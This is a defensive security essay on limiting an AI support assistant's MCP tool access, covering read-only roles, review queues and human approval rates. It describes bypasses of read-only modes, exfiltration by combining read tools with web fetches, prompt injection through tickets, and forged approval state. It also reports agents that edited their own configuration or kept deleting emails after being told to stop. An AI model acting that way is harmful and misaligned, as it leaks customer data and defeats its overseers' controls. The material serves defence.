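With `read_only=true`, the `execute_sql` tool runs queries as a read-only Postgres user. The server also disables 11 other tools that make changes, such as `delete_branch`, `pause_project` and `deploy_edge_function`. Both measures are necessary because a database role can't stop a tool that pauses a project through a different interface. `project_ref` limits the server to one project, and `features` removes groups of tools the agent doesn't need.

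A query can't remove this setting, but a person who edits the client's configuration can. So can a coding agent that can edit its own configuration file, as Windsurf's agent did. Developers also have to turn the setting on. Supabase recommends it and includes it in the addresses its dashboard generates, but the basic example on the project's GitHub page leaves it out. A developer who copies that example gives the agent write access to every project in the organization.

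### A transaction that did not stay read-only

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL relied solely on a read-only transaction to prevent writes. It ran the agent's query inside the transaction and then rolled the transaction back. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the database library accepted several SQL statements in one string, so a caller could end the transaction with the first statement and write to the database with the second. In the demonstration, one message to a chatbot deleted every table.

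The evidence for this flaw is strong. Datadog published a working demonstration, and another researcher had independently reported the flaw eight days after the server's release in November 2024. Anthropic fixed it in its code repository six months after that report and archived the project the same day, but left the published package unpatched. In August 2025 the package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

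A read-only role would have prevented the deletion, because the database checks a role's rights whether or not a transaction is open. It wouldn't have stopped a caller from changing a connection's settings for whoever used it next, because the server reused database connections. Datadog set a time limit of one millisecond this way, which made later queries fail. The patched server accepts only one statement per query and discards the connection after each call.

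AWS, Amazon's cloud company, had similar trouble a year later with a PostgreSQL MCP server that searched queries for forbidden SQL. According to *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so a crafted query could change data in read-only mode. *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, describes a way to run operating system commands on the database's machine. This attack worked only on self-managed PostgreSQL where the MCP server's role had full administrator rights or the right to start programs. AWS calls a role with minimal rights "the strongest control".

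Checks on a query's text keep failing in similar ways. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a server that checked whether a query began with `SELECT` but allowed more statements after it. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 servers. Vivek's company sells a related service, and he dates Datadog's August 2025 study to April 2026, so the count needs checking against Hildebrand's own work.

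The shop can test the assistant's role on a copy of the database. An administrator logs in as that role, turns read-only transactions off and tries to change a record. PostgreSQL should reject the change with a permission error. If the administrator left read-only transactions on, PostgreSQL would reject the change for that reason first, and the test wouldn't show whether the role had too many rights.

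### Can an agent that cannot write do harm?

People who rely on read-only access often assume that an agent that can't write can't do harm. The full argument would be:

1. The agent affects the world only through its tool calls.
2. None of its tools can change stored state.
3. Therefore the agent can't change stored state.
4. Harm requires a change to stored state.
5. Therefore the agent can't do harm.

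A well-chosen database role can make the second premise true for the database. The first premise does not account for the agent's replies. If a hostile ticket leads the agent to tell an employee that a customer is owed €500, the employee may use her own write access to make the payment.

Read-only access does not prevent data theft, because a thief can copy 50,000 customer records without changing any of them. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* describes a flaw of this kind. The server's restricted mode didn't check function names in one part of a query, so an attacker could read files on the database's machine. VulnCheck gives the flaw an overall score of 9.2 out of 10, with a high direct effect on confidentiality and none on integrity. Forkast recommends using a database role without the right to read files, which blocks the attack at the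 database.

Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed the data, while confidentiality means that nobody has improperly seen it. Two models from the 1970s give separate rules for them. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model protects confidentiality, and Kenneth Biba's protects integrity. For a program `p` and a piece of data `d`, the rules are:

```text
                may read if                  may write if
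Bell-LaPadula   secrecy(p) >= secrecy(d)     secrecy(p) <= secrecy(d)
Biba            trust(p)   <= trust(d)       trust(p)   >= trust(d)
```

Bell and LaPadula's rules stop secrets from moving to less secret places. Biba's rules stop unreliable data from affecting more reliable data, so their inequalities are reversed.

In the shop, customer records are secret and help pages are public. The assistant works with secret data, so under Bell-LaPadula it must not write to a help page. It also reads strangers' tickets, so under Biba it must count as untrusted and must not change help pages that customers rely on. Removing `update_article` satisfies both write rules for the help pages.

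The Bell-LaPadula model restricts reading as well as writing. An employee who may see only Belgian customers isn't cleared to read a French customer's record, but a read-only interface will return it unless another control checks her rights. Read-only access therefore protects the integrity of stored data but not its confidentiality, which requires other controls.

Magebit's *magento2-mcp-db-tools*, a module for the online-shop software Magento, includes a tool that runs a single `SELECT` query. Magebit leaves the tool off by default and warns that it gives a client bulk read access to the production database.

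### Reads with side effects

Some reads also change data. A ticketing system may mark a message as read when a program opens it, so an assistant that searches 300 tickets could remove them all from the list of unread messages. Some websites cancel a subscription or confirm an order when anybody opens a link. If `fetch_page` opened such a link from a ticket, it would make that change even though it has no write access to the shop's data.

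Reads can also cost money. Suppose the shop adds an address-checking service that charges €0.02 per lookup. If a planted instruction made the agent check all 50,000 addresses, the shop would pay €1,000, even though no record had changed. A slow query over the whole database could also delay other customers' orders, so a read-only role needs a time limit for each query.

Most services also log reads. The shop needs those logs to notice somebody copying customer records, but the logs don't have to contain the records. The shop could log the employee, the tool and the number of rows, and store customer numbers separately with stricter access.

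Before marking a tool as read-only, a developer can call it on test data and compare stored records, sent messages and charges from before and after the call. If only the log has changed, the label is reasonable.

### Read-only data combined with `fetch_page`

`get_customer` and `fetch_page` could both truthfully carry `readOnlyHint: true`. Together they are enough to steal a record, because the assistant can look up a customer with `get_customer` and put the customer's address into a web request with `fetch_page`. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, that request writes to a public place, even though its HTTP method is `GET`.

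The annotation could even make this theft easier. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say a client might, for example, skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool. Such a client would run both calls without asking the employee.

A separate annotation, `openWorldHint`, indicates that a tool interacts with outside parties. The maintainers suggest that a client could use it to block such tools once a session has accessed private data. The most common combination of annotations that Trofimov and Novikov found was read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world, which applied to 39.9% of the sample, or 7.3% without the large publisher. A client that checked only the read-only hint would treat a tool that contacts strangers' websites the same as one that reads a local calendar.

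Supabase says prompt injection is still its main concern in read-only mode. In the support-ticket demonstration, the setting wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading the secret keys, and a web tool could then have sent them out.

### Making reads narrower

The shop can reduce what a reader sees with a view, which is a stored query that callers can use like a table. An administrator could create one for the Belgian team:

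```sql
CREATE VIEW belgian_customers WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT id, name, street, postcode, city
  FROM customers
  WHERE country = 'BE';

CREATE ROLE belgium_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON belgian_customers TO belgium_reader;
```

The role has no right to the `customers` table itself, so it can read only the five columns of 4,000 records that the view exposes. The `security_barrier` option makes PostgreSQL apply the country condition before any condition in the caller's query that might reveal hidden rows.

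The view could also mask a column, for example by showing only the first letter of an email address, which is enough to check that a caller has given the right address but not to send spam. Microsoft (2026) offers similar controls in its SQL MCP Server, where administrators list the tables, views and stored procedures that agents can use and limit the fields for each role. However, its introductory example grants anonymous callers every permission on a `Customers` table, so a developer who copies it has to narrow the permissions before connecting real data.

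Row-level rules attach to the table instead, so developers don't have to repeat the country condition in every new query. In PostgreSQL, a view normally reads its table with the view owner's rights, so a rule for `belgium_reader` wouldn't apply through the view above. The shop should choose one method and test it.

Vivek recommends that, for each transaction, the server store the permitted group of customers in a database setting that the row-level rule reads. This works when the server's developers write the queries. If the model can send its own SQL, the query may be able to change the setting, so a separate role for each team is safer.

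Row caps and rate limits restrict how fast a permitted reader can collect data. Suppose a customer search returns at most 20 rows a call and the server allows 60 calls an hour:

```text
records per hour = 20 × 60        = 1,200
hours for all    = 50,000 / 1,200 = 41.7
```

Someone who started using a stolen token at six on Friday evening would have every record before noon on Sunday, so those limits help only if an alert reaches someone over the weekend. The table shows how stricter limits and the Belgian restriction change the result.

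| Limit | All 50,000 customers | 4,000 Belgian customers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rows a call, 60 calls an hour | 42 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 5 rows a call, 60 calls an hour | 7 days | 13 hours |
| 1 row a call, 60 calls an hour | 35 days | 2 days 19 hours |
| 200 rows a day in total | 250 days | 20 days |

The daily limit helps most because it also covers the hours when nobody works. An employee who handles 40 tickets a day would rarely reach the limit of 200 records.

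The shop's server needs a limit on the records retrieved across the whole service as well as a limit for each employee. If ten employees can each retrieve 1,200 records an hour, an attacker who reaches all ten conversations can collect everything in a little over four hours.

None of these limits protects a particular person, because someone who wants one customer's home address needs only one row. Only a check on whether the employee needs that record can block the request.

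### What the shop gives up

A read-only assistant can still find a ticket, look up an address and draft a reply. It can't correct a help article or change a customer's address, so an employee has to copy the assistant's text into another program. At two minutes each, 30 such changes a day would take her an hour.

About 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. Most users seem to prefer the convenience of write access, but many may never have seen the read-only option, so leaving it off doesn't show that they accepted the risk.

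Narrower reads can also hinder legitimate work. A masked email address is useless to an employee who has to write to the customer. A row cap can also produce wrong answers. If 300 people complained about late parcels and the search returns 20, the assistant may report 20 complaints. The tool should return the total along with the first 20 rows, or at least indicate that there are more.

The shop could make up for some of the lost write access by giving the assistant a key that can save drafts but not publish them. An employee would then have to read each draft before it appeared on the help pages.

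## Editorial review before content is read or published

If the shop's assistant can only save drafts, a person decides what appears on the help pages. This is an editorial gate, a review that content must pass before agents can read it or before an agent's output takes effect.

A reviewer can check documents before they enter the store that agents search. Copilot had no such check in the EchoLeak attack, so an outsider's email became searchable when it arrived. A reviewer can also check an agent's text before it is published, or a proposed action before it runs. Help articles may need both kinds of review, because an assistant that answers questions from the help pages could later read articles it wrote itself.

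A gate holds content for editorial review before it is read or published. A permission prompt instead lets the person using the agent approve or refuse one call, and an audit checks for bad changes afterwards.

| | Permission prompt | Editorial gate | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agent's user, in the middle of a task | A reviewer whose task is to review | Whoever reads the records later |
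| If nobody looks | The agent waits, or goes ahead if the user has turned prompts off | The content stays in a queue | The change stays live |

### From `update_article` to `propose_article`

The shop could replace its publishing tool with one that adds a proposal to a queue:

1. The model calls `propose_article` with an article number and the new text.
2. The MCP server sends the proposal to the backend with a new key. This key can add proposals to the queue, but it can't approve them or change an article.
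3. The backend stores the text, a hash of the text, and the version of the article it would replace.
4. A reviewer logs in to a separate program, which shows her the difference between the proposal and the current article.
5. If she approves, the program records her name and the hash.
6. A publishing process with its own key checks that the text still matches the approved hash and that nobody has changed the article in the meantime. It then publishes the text and keeps the old version.

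The hash prevents anyone from replacing the text after the review. The backend should store approvals where the assistant's key can't write, because otherwise the assistant could add a proposal already marked as approved. The shop also has to remove the old full-access key from the MCP server and give the reading tools a read-only key.

The same arrangement works for content the assistant reads. If the shop wants the assistant to search suppliers' manuals, staff put each manual in a waiting area, and an indexing process copies only approved versions into the searchable store. Each new version needs its own approval. The assistant's search must exclude the waiting area and the proposal queue, or the assistant will read text that nobody has reviewed.

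### Why separate keys matter more than the prompt

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's context, so no other software enforced it.

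A confirmation window is stronger because ordinary code displays it. But an assistant that still has a publishing key can get around the window through a bug, an auto-approve setting or a second tool that uses the same key. Without a publishing key, the assistant can't publish an article by any of these routes and can only add to the review queue, even if a planted instruction in a ticket controls everything it does. GitHub makes the same argument for its own agent workflows, in which separate jobs have write permission.

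The approval must also come through a login that the agent can't use. In the ServiceNow attack, Costello approved the agent's changes through the same channel he used to give it orders. The shop would have a similar problem if the assistant could use a browser where the reviewer was logged in.

Separate keys guarantee only that somebody with a reviewer's login approved each article. That person may not have read it.

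### Pull requests, wikis and GitHub's safe outputs

Programmers have long reviewed each other's work through pull requests. The author puts a change on a separate branch, the hosting site shows which lines it adds and removes, and the change reaches the main code only when someone merges it. A project can require approval from a person other than the author. It should also cancel that approval when the author adds more changes, since an agent could otherwise insert a harmful line after the review.

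Some wikis hold edits in a similar way. On certain Wikipedia articles, a new user's edit enters the page's history immediately, but ordinary readers who open the page in a browser still see the last accepted version. A program that requests the newest revision could still get the held text, so an agent's search tool must request the accepted one.

GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents on software projects, add automated checks. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read the project but can only save its intended changes to a buffer. After the agent exits, other software discards any kind of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed. That software also limits the number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses from the text. A separate job then makes the remaining changes.

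Code in a pull request waits for a merge, but a comment can go live once it passes the automated checks, so InfoQ's (2026) statement that all changes are "subject to approval before being applied" does not hold for every change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) says that manual approval gates create bottlenecks, and it makes human review optional through a "staged mode" that previews changes without making them. It also says that an agent may write something plausible but inappropriate that stays within every limit. A false refund number poses this problem for the shop, because automated checks can confirm that it looks like a phone number but cannot confirm that it belongs to the shop without a list of the shop's numbers.

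The specification also restricts who can write stored notes that later runs will read. It assigns each run one of four trust levels (merged, approved, unapproved or none), and each level has its own branch of notes that only runs at that level can write to. This prevents a less trusted run from planting a note for a more trusted one. GitHub describes such planting as a violation of the Bell-LaPadula model, but it is the Biba model that forbids it, since Bell-LaPadula allows writing to higher levels.

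### Confirmation requests in MCP

An MCP server can also ask for confirmation in the middle of a tool call. Suppose the shop kept `update_article` and had the server ask the employee first. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) defines, the server would answer the call with something like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
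    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Replace the article on delivery times?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "PROTECTED-STATE"
}
```

The client shows the message to the employee, who can accept, decline or close the window. The client then resends the original call with her answer and an exact copy of `requestState`, which contains whatever the server needs to continue. The server doesn't have to hold a connection open while she decides.

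Because `requestState` passes through the client, the server has to treat it as something an attacker may have written. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a state that records step 1 of a deletion and the names of three files. If the server doesn't protect the state, a hostile client can change it to step 2 and substitute another file. The server would then delete that file as if the user had agreed.

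An HMAC over the state prevents this. The protected state should also include the user, a hash of the call's important arguments and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse one employee's approval for a different article. The client can still send the same approval twice before it expires, so for an action that must happen only once, the server has to record which approvals it has already accepted.

The request is useful for catching honest mistakes. Supabase plans to use it before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. As a gate it has several weaknesses:

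- The server writes the message. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server is asking and to let the user decline, but a dishonest server can describe a harmful action as a harmless one.
- The client may gather answers "from the user or other sources", so an acceptance doesn't prove that a person saw the question.
- Some clients can't display such requests. Körbächer recommends that the server refuse a destructive operation in that case instead of going ahead without confirmation.
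- The MCP server still holds the key that publishes.

A confirmation request is therefore a permission prompt with a standard format. The shop's queue doesn't need one, because `propose_article` can return a proposal number immediately and the reviewer can take a day to decide.

### How well people review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

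Anthropic commissioned a test of how well people review, with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

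The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Its earlier test was less favorable to the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

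A second check by a person added little in the Anthropic experiment. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If human and automated errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16.

Human reviewers did better in Yan's August 2026 experiment. The participants, who didn't work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope ones. About 88% of these participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only about 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was traveling. People seem to judge better when they can see why an action might hurt them. The session was too short to test what happens after hundreds of approval prompts.

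Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. The shop should therefore decide clear cases in code. For example, its queue could automatically reject any proposal with a phone number that isn't on the shop's list.

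Experts also miss errors, as in *EduPanel* (2026), where they checked the ratings a group of AI agents gave to teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but 29% of those off by two, so a slightly wrong refund deadline may be harder to catch than a very wrong one.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It varies with the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the general public abandoned their own answer for a wrong AI suggestion at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets differ from the public in many ways, so this doesn't show that training caused the gap.

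The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If the shop's reviewer can approve with one click but must write an explanation to reject, the page encourages her to approve.

Evidence from real code reviews is weaker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster and received fewer comments than those written only by people, but the AI-assisted changes may have been easier. The paper's own study of software practitioners found that scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure and the consequences of an action. It warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue.

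The shop can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally adding a test proposal with a false phone number. The publishing process blocks these proposals even if a reviewer approves them. The shop would need many tests, because if reviewers catch 18 out of 20, their true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

### The load of 400 proposals a day

Suppose the assistant produces 400 proposals a day, 2% of them are harmful, and a reviewer spends 90 seconds on each and catches 90% of the harmful ones:

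```text
review time       = 400 × 90 seconds = 10 hours
harmful proposals = 400 × 0.02       = 8
harmful published = 8 × (1 - 0.90)   = 0.8 a day
```

One person reviewing for eight hours without a break gets through 320 proposals, so the backlog grows by 80 a day. To keep up, she would have to cut her time per proposal to 72 seconds, and her catch rate would probably fall.

An average of 0.8 a day means four harmful articles get through in a five-day week. If the reviewer catches or misses each article independently, at least one gets through on 57% of days. The 90% catch rate is an assumption, and the published experiments suggest it may be too high.

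| Share of harmful proposals caught | Basis | Harmful articles published a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Assumption | 0.8 |
| 59.6% | People approving every action, Yan | 3.2 |
| 44% | Experts checking ratings, *EduPanel* | 4.5 |
| 13.6% | Testers checking commands, Anthropic | 6.9 |

The table shows how much the result depends on the reviewer, but it isn't a forecast for the shop, because none of these experiments involved help articles. Reviewers would also reject some harmless proposals, about 39 a day at the experts' false-alarm rate of 10%.

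An attacker can deliberately add to the reviewer's load by sending tickets that cause the assistant to propose hundreds of small edits, with the one he wants hidden among them. A limit on proposals per conversation, like GitHub's limit per run, protects the reviewer's attention as well as the site.

### When the reviewer sees something different

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong thing because her screen doesn't show what the software will store or what a model will read. A web page can contain HTML comments, white text on a white background and invisible characters. The reviewer might see an ordinary courier notice, while the model also reads an instruction hidden in it. Supabase warns of a similar trick against permission prompts, where part of the content is outside the visible area of the window.

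The shop should convert each document to plain text, remove or mark invisible characters, and then show the reviewer the complete result. The assistant must read that approved text, not the original file. For a scanned manual, the reviewer should also compare the extracted text with the scan. The shop should then discard the scan or keep it where agents can't open it.

Previewing a proposal can leak data if the reviewer's browser loads an outside image from it, as in EchoLeak, and rejecting the proposal afterwards doesn't undo the leak. The preview should therefore be plain text, with formatting marks and link addresses visible.

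A reviewer may also read only the assistant's summary of a change and not the change itself. If the assistant describes a proposal as "updated delivery times" but the text also contains a new refund number, a busy reviewer may approve it without noticing the number. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this risk for pull requests, whose authors may accept an automatically generated description without checking it. A mistake in the description can then mislead later stages of the review, including the choice of reviewers.

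Anthropic's classifier avoids this kind of persuasion because it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. In tests, it did worse when its input also included the explanations and tool results. The shop's review page should likewise begin with the exact lines that would change, which ordinary code can find by comparing the two versions. The assistant's summary can go below them or be left out.

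### Tickets that cannot wait

A customer whose parcel has gone missing shouldn't have to wait for a reviewer before the assistant can read her ticket, and reviewing every ticket first would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. The shop can let the assistant read new tickets immediately, as long as the conversation has no outbound channel. If staff want to turn a good answer from a ticket into a help article, that text goes through the review queue.

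On the way out, the shop can sort proposals by risk:

| Proposal | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A delivery time changed to a whole number from 1 to 30 | Publish automatically and keep the old version |
| New wording without links, phone numbers or payment details | One reviewer |
| A new phone number, link or refund rule | A reviewer who checks it against the shop's own records |

Code should sort the proposals by risk based on the changed lines, because a hijacked assistant would label its own proposal as low risk. If 340 of the 400 proposals are simple number changes, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each of the other 60 and finish in five hours.

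Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automated checker approve all his own coding work but reviews each action himself when the agent comments on other people's pull requests.

Automatic publishing is safer when the shop can restore the old version with one click, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer. The shop can then correct a wrong delivery time after an audit the next morning, with little harm done. But restoring the page doesn't help a customer who has already called an attacker's phone number and given out her card details. It also doesn't protect a customer whose address was published, since someone could have copied it while the page was live.

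### Data that leaves before the review

Editorial review covers only the content submitted for it. If text in a ticket causes the assistant to leak a customer's record through `fetch_page`, the data leaves during that call. The assistant might then submit a good article about delivery times, and the reviewer would approve it without seeing any sign of the leak.

A permission prompt can stop a call before it is sent, which is why the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show users a tool's arguments first. But given the measured approval rates, a tired employee is an unreliable last check on a long web address, so the shop still needs the egress proxy.

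Editorial review also doesn't cover the assistant's replies to employees, who may act on wrong advice before anyone checks it. The review queue holds a copy of anything the assistant puts in a proposal. If that includes a customer's street address and phone number, every reviewer can read them, even those who aren't allowed to open the customer's record. The shop should restrict access to the queue, search new proposals for personal details before a reviewer opens them, and delete rejected proposals after a short time.
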